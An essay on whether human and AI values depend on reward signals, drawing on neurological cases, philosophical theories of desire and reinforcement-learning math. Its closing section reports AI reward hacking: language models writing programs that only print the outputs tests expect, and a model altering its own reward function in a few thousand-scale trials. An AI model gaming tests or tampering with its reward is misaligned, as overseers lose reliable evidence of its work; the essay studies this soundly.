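Kim's case also bears on love. Many psychologists think that babies need physical contact to form secure attachments, partly because infant macaques prefer clinging to a soft cloth "mother" over a wire one that gives milk. As a baby, Kim took no interest in blankets or other soft things. Yet she is close to her family, has kept friends from high school and college, and talks about love, intimacy and disappointment with fitting emotion. Mason and colleagues think she recognised her parents' affection through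 their gaze, their voices and the way they moved her, which would mean that she learned to love from the signals she did have.

John Wentworth, who co-wrote the LessWrong account of reward signals as evidence about values, believes he is missing a signal and had no substitute for it. In November 2025 he reported that he gets crushes but doesn't feel companionate love, the warm connection people have with relatives and long-term partners. He had been puzzled that friends seemed happy in relationships that looked bad to him, and a reader suggested that they were feeling something he wasn't. He didn't recognise the physical sensation of love when other people described it. His partner of ten years had sometimes suspected that he didn't feel this kind of love, and he remembered reacting unusually little to the deaths of pets as a child.

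Wentworth suspected a fault in his response to oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain, so he had his genome sequenced. One copy of his oxytocin receptor gene was missing one letter of DNA near the start. The cell reads DNA three letters at a time, so the missing letter garbles nearly all of the protein. But people have two copies of the gene, and one good copy may be enough. He also had several single-letter substitutions, a couple of which the protein-modelling program AlphaFold predicted to be harmful. If these were on his other copy, he might have no working receptors, but if they were on the copy that was already broken, the other one would be fine.

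Standard sequencing can't show which copy of a gene a mutation is on, so Wentworth had his parents sequenced too. One parent had the missing letter, but both had the substitutions, so the results didn't settle the question. A commenter argued that the variants were probably not very damaging, since both parents carried them and neither seemed to share the trait. But each parent could have one good copy while Wentworth inherited two bad ones. Still, variants found in both parents are more likely to be common in the population, and common variants rarely disable a gene. Sequencing longer stretches of his DNA would show which copy each variant is on. He and a couple of other people also tried an oxytocin nasal spray, but nobody noticed any effect, so the trial couldn't distinguish him from them.

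Wentworth doesn't want to feel companionate love. He wrote that he would look at a button for repairing his receptors much as he looks at a syringe of heroin. He expects love would give him a large, easy source of happiness, and that his ambitions would suffer. However, he didn't advise people who already feel love to switch it off. He thought this would leave them depressed, and that never having had the feeling is importantly different from losing it.

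Learning theory supports that last distinction. Someone who loses the feeling would still expect warmth from an evening with their family and be disappointed when it didn't come. Someone who never had the feeling expects no warmth and gets none, so there is no prediction error. That explains why such a person might be content, but it doesn't show whether they would be better off with the feeling, even by their own standards.

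Several commenters thought he would. One compared him to a person born unable to feel joy, who might also see no point in it. On this view, such a person already values good experiences, so gaining joy would give them a new kind of good experience without changing their values. Another said he was judging love by its worst cases, like someone who refuses to start enjoying exercise because some athletes wreck their bodies. A third described companionate love as a mild, pleasant warmth that most adults can fit into their lives, and a new father said his ambitions hadn't shrunk since his son's birth. One reader accepted Wentworth's picture and generalised it, suggesting that people build their considered values out of their immediate urges, so someone who lacks an urge finds other things to endorse.

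The dispute would be hard to settle even if his receptors were repaired for a year. If he ended up glad of the feeling, the critics could say he had discovered a value he already had, and he could say he had acquired a new one, as he had feared. Switching the receptors off again and asking whether he wanted the feeling back wouldn't help either, because by then he would have a stored value for it, and both sides would expect him to miss it.

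His report is at most suggestive evidence for the origin claim. He lacks a feeling and, as the claim predicts, doesn't value what it would have led him to value. But this is one person's account of himself, and he already held a theory that values depend on reward signals. The same temperament could have made him both less affectionate and more ambitious. It is also uncertain whether broken oxytocin receptors would prevent attachment at all.

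Prairie voles provide the best evidence on that point because they are among the few mammals that form lasting pair bonds. Earlier experiments found that drugs that block the oxytocin receptor disrupt pair bonding in adult voles. In 2023, Berendzen and colleagues reported that after a week with a mate, voles bred without a working receptor still preferred that mate to a stranger. Here, a signal missing from birth did less harm than one blocked in adulthood, the opposite of what one would expect from the origin claim.

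Development probably explains much of the difference, since a brain that grows up without a receptor can come to rely on other signals, while a drug gives it no time to adjust. The drugs may also have affected other receptors. And they interfered with forming a new bond, which is little evidence about whether an old one would survive.

The mutant voles did, however, take longer than ordinary voles to prefer their partner. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, tested them after shorter periods with a mate. Ordinary females prefer their partner after six hours together and ordinary males after five days, but mutants of either sex had no preference at those points. Mutant females caught up within a day and mutant males within a week. Even then, when their partner was absent, mutants of both sexes were friendlier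 than ordinary voles to strangers of the opposite sex. Losing the receptor had therefore left the preference for a partner intact but weakened the rejection of others.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the mutants produced oxytocin in an altered pattern, and that certain genes in the nucleus accumbens no longer changed their activity with pair bonding, as they normally do. These findings support the idea that the missing receptor changed how the brain developed. Some groups had as few as eight animals. The journal's editors called the evidence solid but asked for larger samples.

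The vole results make it less likely that a broken receptor alone would leave a person without attachments. They can't show whether a person without the receptor would feel love, because we don't know whether a vole that huddles with its mate feels anything like the warmth Wentworth's friends described to him.

### Prefrontal damage in infancy and in adulthood

The early and late cases are easiest to compare when the damage is in the same place. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes, helps people weigh up how good different things are. Adults with damage there often keep their intelligence but start making disastrous decisions about money, work and relationships.

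*Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Like patients injured as adults, they had normal basic cognitive abilities but behaved very badly towards other people and took little account of the future. Neither punishment nor treatment had changed their behaviour. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that patients injured as adults are more likely to hurt themselves than others. The two patients injured in infancy, however, lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes violent, apparently without remorse.

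These two patients also had a poor grasp of social and moral rules, whereas patients injured as adults can usually still explain why an action is wrong. According to the University of Washington's *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior*, the researchers put the two patients' moral reasoning at the level of a ten-year-old. Doctors in Boston had earlier described two similar adults whose moral development had apparently stopped at an immature stage.

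In a 2014 study, Taber-Thomas and colleagues gave people short stories in which someone could gain by breaking a moral rule or harming another person. People with ventromedial damage from childhood or adolescence were unusually willing to approve of the selfish action, as were people with psychopathy. People whose similar damage occurred in adulthood rejected selfish rule-breaking as often as healthy people did.

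Early damage harms moral judgement more than late damage does, as the origin claim predicts. The adults seem to have kept what they learned before their injuries, while those injured as children never fully learned it. Conduct, however, deteriorates in both groups. A father injured at 40 may sincerely say that parents should look after their children and still gamble away the rent. His judgement is some evidence that he has kept the value, but he may only be repeating a rule that no longer matters much to him.

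The prefrontal cases also differ from the others in what is damaged. People born unable to feel pain lack an incoming signal, whereas people with ventromedial damage can still enjoy food and feel pain but seem to have trouble storing or comparing the values of things. Fellows and Farah tested this in 2007 by asking people which they preferred in a series of pairs, such as two foods or two colours. The task involved no risk, learning or reward. People with ventromedial damage chose less consistently than both healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. For example, someone might choose apples over pears and pears over plums, but then plums over apples.

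Inconsistent choices like these could come from stable values that the brain compares badly. Suppose apples are worth 6 to someone, pears 5 and plums 4, and random noise shifts each value whenever they choose. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, they pick apples over pears 92 per cent of the time, and their choices among the three pairs are circular (such as apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples) less than 1 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 3, they pick apples over pears only 59 per cent of the time, and their choices are circular about 22 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. The average values are the same in both cases. But unstable stored values would produce similar choices, so Fellows and Farah's experiment can't show which explanation is right.

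The distinction between signal and storage isn't always clear. Anderson's two patients also had abnormal bodily responses when their choices could lead to punishment. For example, they lacked the slight sweating that normally precedes a risky choice. But responding before a punishment depends on having learned to expect it, so this is at least partly a failure of stored value. Both patients grew up in stable homes with siblings who turned out well, and they presumably received much the same praise and scolding as their siblings did. Reward signals may be necessary for acquiring moral values, but they were apparently not enough for these two people, because the damaged brain couldn't make lasting use of them.

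*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, a report on a patient born with an abnormality in this region, suggests two possible reasons why early damage is worse. Other parts of the brain may need a healthy ventromedial cortex to develop normally, and people injured later may be able to draw on emotional lessons they learned beforehand. Only the second explanation is the origin claim. On the first, early damage is worse because it impairs more of the brain, regardless of what the person had learned.

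The samples are too small to separate these explanations. In a later study by the group that published the 1999 report, five of seven people with early prefrontal damage had the expected combination of poor social behaviour and otherwise fairly normal abilities. One had broader cognitive problems and one had no significant impairment. This result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent. People with early damage who grow up kind and reliable also have less reason to see a neurologist, so the true rate may well be lower than the rate seen in clinics. A comparison group with childhood damage outside the frontal lobes didn't show the same pattern, so growing up with a brain injury is unlikely to be the whole cause.

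## What the cases show about theories of desire

The medical cases seem to offer a short refutation of the claim that values consist in reward signals:

1. If having a value consists in having certain reward signals, anyone who loses those signals loses the value.
2. Some people have lost the signals.
3. Some of these people still have the value.
4. So having a value does not consist in having reward signals.

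The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the claim has to reject at least one of them.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but its force depends on which signals count. They can't be only the signals he has at this moment, because a father in dreamless sleep presumably has no reward signals about his daughter, yet he still values her. If signals from his whole life count, illness can't remove those he has already had, and premise 2 is false of everyone. The argument can only succeed if premise 1 is about how his brain would respond now if he woke up and saw her.

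No known patient has lost every reward response. Parkinson's disease leaves some dopamine and the brain's own opioids, and moderately depressed people still cheer up after a surprise win. The argument could instead be about a single value, such as a mother's love for her children when hugging them no longer gives her any pleasure. Even then, her distress at feeling nothing is arguably a negative reward signal.

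The best support for premise 3 comes from the two doctors on haloperidol, who complained within minutes that they couldn't start things they still wanted to do. Others describe a loss of drive differently. In a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder mentions a woman who lay immobile for a time after an injury to brain areas that organise movement. She later said she hadn't spoken because she had "nothing to say". Her injury was not to the reward system, so she is not a counterexample, but people who can't act evidently don't always feel held back.

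A weaker version of the argument requires only a partial loss of reward signalling. If values consist in reward signals, they should weaken as the signals weaken, yet depressed people rate their goals as just as important as healthy people do. But depression seems to weaken reward signalling only modestly on average, and the studies of goals were too small to rule out an equally modest drop in these ratings.

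The numbered argument therefore doesn't refute every reward theory. It is a stronger objection to some than to others, depending on which part of the reward system each theory picks out.

### Desire as what the brain treats as a reward

A desire is intrinsic if the person wants the thing for its own sake. On many philosophical theories of desire, a value is roughly an intrinsic desire that the person also endorses on reflection.

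According to the most common theory, to want something is to be disposed to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a version in which Janet wants a yellow mango if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her one. A paralysed patient is a difficult case for this theory, but a defender can reply that the patient still has the disposition and the illness stops it from showing, as careful packing stops a fragile glass from breaking.

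Schroeder thinks the theory is wrong even about healthy people. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) he argues that habits and intentions also move people to act, so moving people can't be what makes something a desire. People also want things that no action could bring about, such as never to have been born. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, without enjoying it or seeing any reason for it. The man is disposed to turn on radios, but it seems wrong to say that he wants to.

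*In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder 2014) develops Schroeder's alternative. On their view, desiring something consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. In one of their examples, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, times a backward step to match his partner's movement, and his partner smiles. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a signal that strengthens his tendency to make that step, then he desires the smile, or something it stands for, such as his partner's approval. The more a thing contributes to the learning signal, the more strongly he desires it.

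Desires normally lead to action and feeling, but on this view they don't have to. Atheist Ethicist's *The Reward System Theory of Desire* (2018), a blog post on the book, compares a desire to lightning, which causes thunder but would still be lightning without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory even allows desires in a creature that by nature can't move or feel, as long as it can represent things and learn from them in the right way.

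This makes the theory well suited to cases of apathy. On this view, KD, whose strokes left him too apathetic to set up his music system, may have wanted music all along, depending on whether hearing it would still have produced a learning signal.

Arpaly and Schroeder also use patients with severe Parkinson's disease as evidence for their theory. They regard these patients as otherwise intact people with badly damaged reward systems. If the brain had another system that could drive action or produce joy, its effects should be visible in these patients, but Arpaly and Schroeder write that "no such systems have come to light" (quoted by Atheist Ethicist).

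The claim that joy depends on dopamine now looks doubtful, since rats with almost no dopamine enjoyed sugar and apathetic patients with Parkinson's disease give milkshakes normal ratings. The claim that action depends on dopamine is stronger. Mice without dopamine can walk and eat when given caffeine, but the caffeine may be replacing the missing signal rather than revealing a second system for action.

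The review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more basic objection. If causing action is not essential to desire, then the fact that patients stop acting does not show that their desires are gone, or that those desires were ever located in the damaged system. People may need dopamine to act on any desire, even if some desires come from elsewhere in the brain. The reviewer suggests that these could be desires based on judgements of what would be best, regardless of how rewarding it would be.

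It is also unclear whether a patient with no dopamine would have any desires on this theory. According to an earlier review of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he places desires mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, which sends signals to the dopamine neurons. Parkinson's disease kills those neurons. If a desire is the orbitofrontal structure and its outgoing connections, it survives their loss, but if it is the power to produce a reward signal, it does not. Schroeder defines a desire as a standing readiness to contribute to reward signals, which seems to favour the view that the desire is lost. But it is much easier to believe that desires survive in a paralysed man who, asked about his family, would still hope they were well.

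Bodily needs raise a different difficulty. Food is more rewarding to a hungry person, so Schroeder treats the desire for food as a means of satisfying a standing desire for a stable body chemistry. One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post gave a similar account of salt-hungry rats. But as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic objects, it is a stretch to say that the only thing a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake is the right level of blood sugar.

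The theory would be hard to defend if a person kept finding new ways to get something, enjoyed getting it and endorsed wanting it, but showed no reward-based learning from it. No one has described such a person. The dopamine-deficient mice raise a different problem, because they learned to prefer the place where they had received morphine. A defender can reply that opioid signals are also part of the reward system. That keeps the definition intact, but the defender must then give up the claim that the reward system is the dopamine circuit, and damage to that circuit can no longer test the theory.

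### Desire as predicted reward

A healthy reward system tracks both the reward it receives and the reward it predicts. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the response to reward received. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, argues instead that to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding.

Pober begins with Homer and Marge from *The Simpsons*. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one, his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. Marge expects to hate frog's legs, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. On the original theory, Homer has not wanted a Milky Way since childhood, and Marge wanted frog's legs all along. Pober grants that Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog's legs do. But it is more natural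 to say that Homer wanted the bar and was disappointed, and that Marge acquired a new desire at dinner.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to move a person before they get what they want. The response to a reward comes too late to do that, whereas the prediction is active as soon as something suggests that the reward is coming. The desire that gets Homer to unwrap the bar must therefore be an active prediction. Pober adds that Homer's lasting desire for Milky Ways, which he has even when asleep, must be the standing state that produces such predictions.

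Arpaly and Schroeder considered this option but rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are not. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in what the person should do with it. If you believe that Boston will be sunny tomorrow and wake to grey skies, you should drop the belief. If you only wanted it to be sunny, you can keep the desire, and if you had a weather machine, you could act on it. A prediction of reward could likewise serve as a desire if the brain uses it to guide action.

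The two theories have different implications for some kinds of damage. Suppose a concert used to be worth 10 to a woman, and an illness makes every concert register as zero, though her brain can still learn. On the original theory, her desire for concerts ends on the day she falls ill. On Pober's theory, it lasts until she starts going to concerts again, then fades a little with each one, as the value of the café's pastries did. Now suppose another woman enjoys every concert, but her brain no longer predicts any reward from the next one, much as some depressed people expect little from things they would enjoy. The original theory implies that she still wants to go as much as ever, and Pober's implies that she doesn't.

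Pober's verdicts fit ordinary speech better in both cases. The newly ill woman who buys a ticket and is dismayed to feel nothing plainly wanted to go. The other woman may need a friend to drag her out, and it sounds odd to insist she wants to go, though she might well say music matters to her.

That last point suggests that the theory is better at explaining what moves people than what they value. The depressed mother has hugged her children for six months and felt nothing, so her brain may now predict no reward from the next hug. She can still believe that closeness with them would be wonderful, but Pober, like Arpaly and Schroeder, distinguishes such beliefs from the reward system's expectations. If those expectations have fallen to zero and she still wants her old feelings back for her children's sake, his theory leaves out something she values. Researchers could look for such cases by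 measuring whether depressed parents' pupils widen when they are about to see their children, as they have done with monetary rewards in people with Parkinson's disease.

Atheist Ethicist revises the original theory in a similar way. It identifies a desire with the importance that reward signals raise or lower, not with whatever triggers those signals. The post adds that rewards can't change some desires, such as the aversion to pain. On this version, damage that stopped all updating would leave every desire unchanged.

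The choice between received and predicted reward also affects how harshly we should judge people with addictions. Arpaly and Schroeder's example is a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. Most people would think even worse of a parent who did so to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder attribute this to addiction making the brain overestimate the coming reward, which adds a push that is not part of the person's desire. On Pober's theory, the inflated prediction is the desire, so this excuse fails, though there may be others. His theory also implies that the woman who became interested in vacuum cleaners on a dopamine drug really wanted them. That seems right, but she found the interest bizarre, so a theory of values would also need a condition about what she endorsed.

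### Reward signals as evidence

In reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to get. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that nothing in people can easily play both roles, because a teaching signal has to be simple enough to be innate, while the target has to give a person's pursuits their point.

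One option, which he calls nativism, is that reward consists of innate signals set off by things like food, sex and injury. He objects that love and science would then matter only as ways of getting more of these signals. He also objects that if the signal itself were the target, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. People regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection. The woman who stimulated her own thalamus all day shows both the pathology and the resistance, since she neglected her family for the dial and also begged others to keep it from her.

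Reward might instead be the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. De Font-Reaulx objects that people presumably acquire such goals by learning, and that learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide. He adds that a wish to prove a theorem works very differently in the mind from a response to calories. His point about learning is not decisive, because innate rewards might teach a child their first goals, which later become rewards in their own right, much as the origin claim supposes. But a defender of this view would still have to explain why only some means become ends.

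His own answer is that reward signals are evidence. Light on the retina helps the brain judge how far away a tree is, but the brain's estimate is about the tree, not the light. Reward signals likewise help the brain estimate a quantity he calls basic value, which is what the person is really trying to get.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter, θ, fixes the basic value of each step the agent might take. The agent can't observe θ. It receives observations, including reward signals, whose probabilities depend on θ, and it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each possible θ. Its estimate of how good something is averages over these possibilities:

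estimated value = sum over every θ of (belief in θ × value if θ is true)

Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure that concerts are worth 10 to her and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are worth nothing, so her estimate of their value is 9.9. She expects to enjoy 90 per cent of concerts if they are valuable and 10 per cent if they aren't. Then an illness that she doesn't know about makes every concert feel flat. After three concerts, her confidence that they are valuable has dropped to about 12 per cent, and her estimate to 1.2. If she knew that the illness made all concerts feel flat, whatever they were worth, she would learn nothing about their value from those three, and her estimate would stay at 9.9.

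This is the "explaining away" that Wentworth and Lorell describe, but they define values as whatever best compresses a person's reward signals, whereas de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. On his theory, losing reward signals would therefore deprive a person of evidence without changing what the evidence was about. He also denies that anything in the world has to correspond to basic value. He says we could explain the behaviour of a man who pursues holiness even if nothing were holy.

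In this model too, the ordinary learning rule converges on the correct values if the signals are right on average and standard assumptions hold. It fails if the signals are consistently misleading, as when healthy eating is what matters but the signal tracks sugar. Someone whose depression weakens the signal from good news but not from bad news is in this position, and more experience would only make their estimates worse.

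Evidentialism predicts, as ordinary temporal-difference learning does not, that telling patients early on that their illness blunts pleasure should help protect their values, even if it doesn't restore any enjoyment. If informed and uninformed patients stopped caring about their old interests equally fast, that would count against the theory. However, the knowledge might protect patients' considered estimates of value but not their gut-level ones, just as a visual illusion persists after we have measured the lines. Evidentialists should therefore say before the test which estimates they expect to survive.

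A forum comment by paul dfr draws the same contrast between reward as the target and reward as evidence, and adds that an agent unsure of its reward signals has reason to avoid irreversible actions. By this reasoning, a newly depressed pianist can stop playing if she must, but shouldn't sell her piano.

The definition of basic value fits apathy less well. If basic value regulates motivation in proportion to its size, the doctors on haloperidol should have cared less about their work as their motivation collapsed, but they complained bitterly. De Font-Reaulx could reply that it regulates motivation only in a normally working brain. He also concludes that nothing is valuable simply as an end or as a means, because every motive aims at basic value. His own complaint about nativism, that it makes love a way of getting something else, could then be made against his theory. He might answer that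 basic value is the mind's measure of how much love matters, rather than something further that love produces.

### Values in how a person divides up the options

According to all of these theories, people's values lie in some quantity they attach to things. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that people's values are also present in which options and outcomes they distinguish, before they attach any quantity to them.

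Aronowitz's example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", where someone else might ask "spicy or not?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, because she has given up her old values in one sense but still has them in another.

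One could reply that such divisions merely reflect what a person finds rewarding. Aronowitz agrees that this is true of some artificial agents. A designer could choose the best way for a maze-running program to divide up its maze with a simple formula:

value of a division = value of the best plan it allows − cost of using it

A program rewarded for trimming the hedges would need to represent their height, and one rewarded for escaping the maze would not, so the rewards explain the divisions. In people, she argues, other factors explain much of how the divisions are made. German speakers watching a film of someone moving are less likely than French speakers to mark a new event when the person changes direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there. Divisions also persist because long-term memory changes slowly, and redoing them whenever a person's values shifted would take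 a lot of effort.

Her formula predicts that people should plan more crudely if damage makes every plan register as worth nothing. Suppose a father can divide up his week by each child's needs, which allows a plan worth 10 and takes 4 units of mental effort, or use a cruder division, which allows a plan worth 5 and takes 1 unit. Subtracting effort from worth gives the careful division 6 and the crude one 4, so he should use the careful one. If an illness makes every plan register as worth nothing, the scores become −4 and −1, and he should switch to the crude one. If he still asks whether the youngest has eaten and when the eldest needs collecting, his divisions don't depend only on his current rewards.

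Such a father might be acting out of habit, though, and so might Masha. She disowns the dietary rules, so if a value has to be something a person endorses, her lunchtime question is only a leftover from a value. Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested whether people's past values survive in the way they now divide their options. Her view would lose most of its support if people's current rewards, surroundings and mental effort were enough to predict how they divide them.

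### Valuing as judging

Perhaps valuing something is judging that there is reason to protect or pursue it. T. M. Scanlon defends a theory of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that judgements about reasons are what move people to act intentionally. A craving for cake may keep drawing someone's attention to the chocolate frosting, but they don't eat the cake until they judge that the frosting is a reason to eat it.

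In his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, Schroeder tests this against the brain's wiring. Perceptions and thoughts constantly prepare many possible movements, and the basal ganglia hold all of them back until a combination of thought and reward signals releases one. He considers three ways a defender of Scanlon could accommodate the reward signals.

A defender of this view could say that judgements can produce action without desires. Schroeder finds only two ways this could happen. In the first, thought directly overrides the brain's brake on movement, roughly as in the tics of Tourette syndrome. The second is habit. In an experiment he cites on habit learning, people guessed "rain" or "shine" from pictures and learned whether they were right. People with amnesia improved though they could not remember the training, while people with Parkinson's disease remembered it but kept guessing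 almost at random. Schroeder says neither route describes ordinary deliberate action, because it is not a tic or a habit.

The defender could instead say that the activity of the reward system is itself the judgement. That would mean a patient whose Parkinson's disease has destroyed that activity can no longer judge what they have reason to do. But patients don't change what they say about their reasons as the disease gets worse, and Schroeder thinks the obvious interpretation is that their judgements are intact and they have trouble acting on them. The reward system also seems to lack the connections that would let people be aware of such judgements or remember them.

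Finally, a judgement might be sincere only if it is linked to the reward system. Schroeder answers that paralysed patients don't seem insincere. Besides, the look of a painting or the taste of a mango can trigger reward signals and move someone to linger or reach out, without any judgement about reasons.

This is a good case against the claim that judgements are the only source of action, but a much weaker one against the claim that valuing is judging. Someone could drop Scanlon's account of action, keep his account of reasons, and say that severely ill patients go on valuing what they always did. Schroeder's description of the patients would then support premise 3 of the numbered argument. His objection would also apply to the original reward theory, since saying that a paralysed patient desires nothing is just as extraordinary as saying that they judge nothing. However, his description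 needs better evidence, because researchers have rarely asked people with Parkinson's disease what matters to them.

Judging that something is good may also not be enough for valuing it. Lauria and Deonna imagine a clinically depressed Othello who thinks it would be good for Desdemona to do well but doesn't want it. Some philosophers explain such cases by saying that to desire something is for it to seem good to you, which is different from believing that it is good. The depressed mother would then still believe that her children are precious, though they no longer seem so to her. If desire requires this seeming, she has lost her desire, but her wish to have it back suggests that her belief is more than words she repeats.

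A clear counterexample to the judgement view would be a patient who sincerely says their work matters, feels nothing about losing it, and turns down a safe pill that would let them care again. KD came close in one respect, because he knew he had changed and seemed unconcerned. But he took the drugs his doctors offered, and no one recorded whether he thought his old life was still worth having.

### Whether the database reply can be tested

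The database reply treats reward as the source of a person's values, even when the person has to restore it from the cache of stored value. Arpaly and Schroeder can't use this reply, because they identify a desire with how the reward system is currently set up to respond. On Pober's theory, a desire is itself a kind of stored value, so it was already in the cache. For de Font-Reaulx, reward and stored value both provide evidence about a separate ground truth.

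The claim that lasting values were stored from earlier rewards can easily become untestable as a general defence of reward's priority. A defender can say that a patient's values depended on reward if they fade, and that they were stored if they last. To avoid this, the defender has to look at cases where current rewards and stored values disagree while both are working. If reward has priority, current rewards should prevail in those cases.

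Dopamine drugs provide such cases. The woman's brain apparently treated vacuum cleaners as highly rewarding, but her existing values gave them no special importance, and she sided with those values. A defender can say that the drug had corrupted the database. This is reasonable if the corruption is identified pharmacologically. But if the only sign of corruption is that a reward conflicts with what the person already cares about, then stored values determine which rewards count, and reward no longer has priority.

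The defender therefore needs to settle which signals are faulty before asking patients how they feel about them. Mr. B. came to love Johnny Cash while electrodes stimulated his nucleus accumbens. The stimulation interfered with his reward system at least as directly as the drug had interfered with the woman's, so if her urge was a fault, his love of Cash was too. Anyone who thinks that he had found something he valued, while she had only a strange urge, is relying on whether each of them endorsed the desire.

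## What the cases imply for how AI systems acquire values

Engineers can shut off an AI system's reward completely by changing a line of code. The effect depends on how the system learns from reward and whether it is still learning.

### What reward does in training

In reinforcement learning, a numerical reward adjusts an agent's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses its actions. In a language model, which generates text a piece at a time, the policy is the model itself and an action can be a whole answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the update behind the most widely used methods, which engineers call policy-gradient methods:

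change in policy = α × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action

The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the action more likely. The bracket sets how far to adjust them, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline is roughly the reward the agent usually gets, and α is the learning rate.

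Suppose a program answers customers' questions. When it doesn't know the answer, it admits this 80 per cent of the time and otherwise bluffs. Its policy has one adjustable number, and the learning rate, α, is 1. If an admission earns a reward of 1 and the baseline is 0, a single update raises the chance of an admission from 80 to about 83 per cent.

If the reward and the baseline are both 0, the difference between them is 0, so training never changes the policy. Grosse and Ba use the same case to explain the method in *CSC421/2516 Lecture 20*, where they note that without a baseline, an answer that earns no reward does not change the policy.

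With a learned baseline of 0.8, a reward of 0 makes the bracket −0.8, and one unrewarded admission of ignorance lowers the chance of the next from 80 to about 77 per cent. An unrewarded bluff raises that chance from 80 to about 88 per cent. Admissions are four times as common as bluffs, but each moves the policy's number a quarter as far, so the two effects cancel out on average and there is no overall trend towards extinction. The habit still usually weakens at first, because the program is likely to admit ignorance several times before it next bluffs. Meanwhile the baseline is falling. If it drops by a tenth of its value with each update, it is below 0.1 after 20 updates, and the policy has nearly stopped changing.

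A behaviour fades steadily under this rule only if some alternative has a higher net reward. If each admission reduced the reward by 0.1 and bluffing didn't reduce it, updates would on average make admitting slightly less likely. The same applies to a rat pressing a lever, because pressing takes effort and resting doesn't.

Many language models instead learn by a group-relative method, which samples several answers to one question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If one of eight answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125, so the method reinforces the good answer and discourages the others. If all eight earn the same, each reward minus the average is 0. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance, notes that such a group contributes no gradient. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to judge image quality, reports this for 3,282 of 20,832 groups,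 or about 16 per cent. Under this method, a total loss of reward therefore stops learning from reward and leaves the policy unchanged.

The one exception is that some versions add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If every reward became equal, only the penalty would still change the model, and further training would gradually undo what reward had taught. This is the closest parallel in language-model training to the maintenance claim, that reward keeps values in place by refreshing them. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out, and Lambert notes that many recent training programs for reasoning do the same.

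A language model's weights are usually fixed once a company releases it. The model then answers millions of questions without receiving a reward for any of them, and whatever dispositions it has persist because nothing is changing them. This absence of reward, which would be catastrophic for a person, is normal for a released model.

### Three views of what reward is for

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training with reward doesn't generally produce an agent that cares about reward. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste sets off a reward signal, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Hardly any of these thoughts were about reward, so the person learns to go out for pizza, not to seek reward. Similarly, an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin learns routines for finding and binning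 it. If the agent later discovers a button that delivers the reward directly, it may not press it, because it has no history of acting for the sake of reward and may foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to keep doing so and leave rubbish on the floor.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory, in which an agent's values are many separate routines, or "shards". Past reward built these shards, and particular situations activate them. The theory predicts that if reward stopped, the shards would remain until further training changed them. This is a version of the origin claim, that reward is needed to acquire values but not to keep them.

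Turner points out that most people don't "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward system for its own sake. He thinks they learned to care about things like dogs through reward, and now refuse to become people who would care only about the reward. Refusing heroin in everyday life is fairly weak evidence for this, because people who refuse it still get plenty of reward from things like their dogs. The doctors on haloperidol are better evidence, because they still wanted to do their work with much of their dopamine blocked.

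Turner also concedes that some people care a lot about reward, and he suspects that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure. The case of the depressed mother who wants to feel love for her children again fits this. If she cared only about how her children were doing, she could be content as long as they were well.

In a later essay, Turner distinguishes two behaviors that people call "reward hacking". One is finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that only prints the answers its tests expect. Language models do this often. The other is pursuing the reward number itself, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of some 33,000 trials, even though its training was meant to lead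 it gradually to do so. This is evidence that tampering is rare, but it is weaker evidence about motives because, as Turner says, a model could choose its actions for the sake of reward without tampering, and no one has a reliable test for that.

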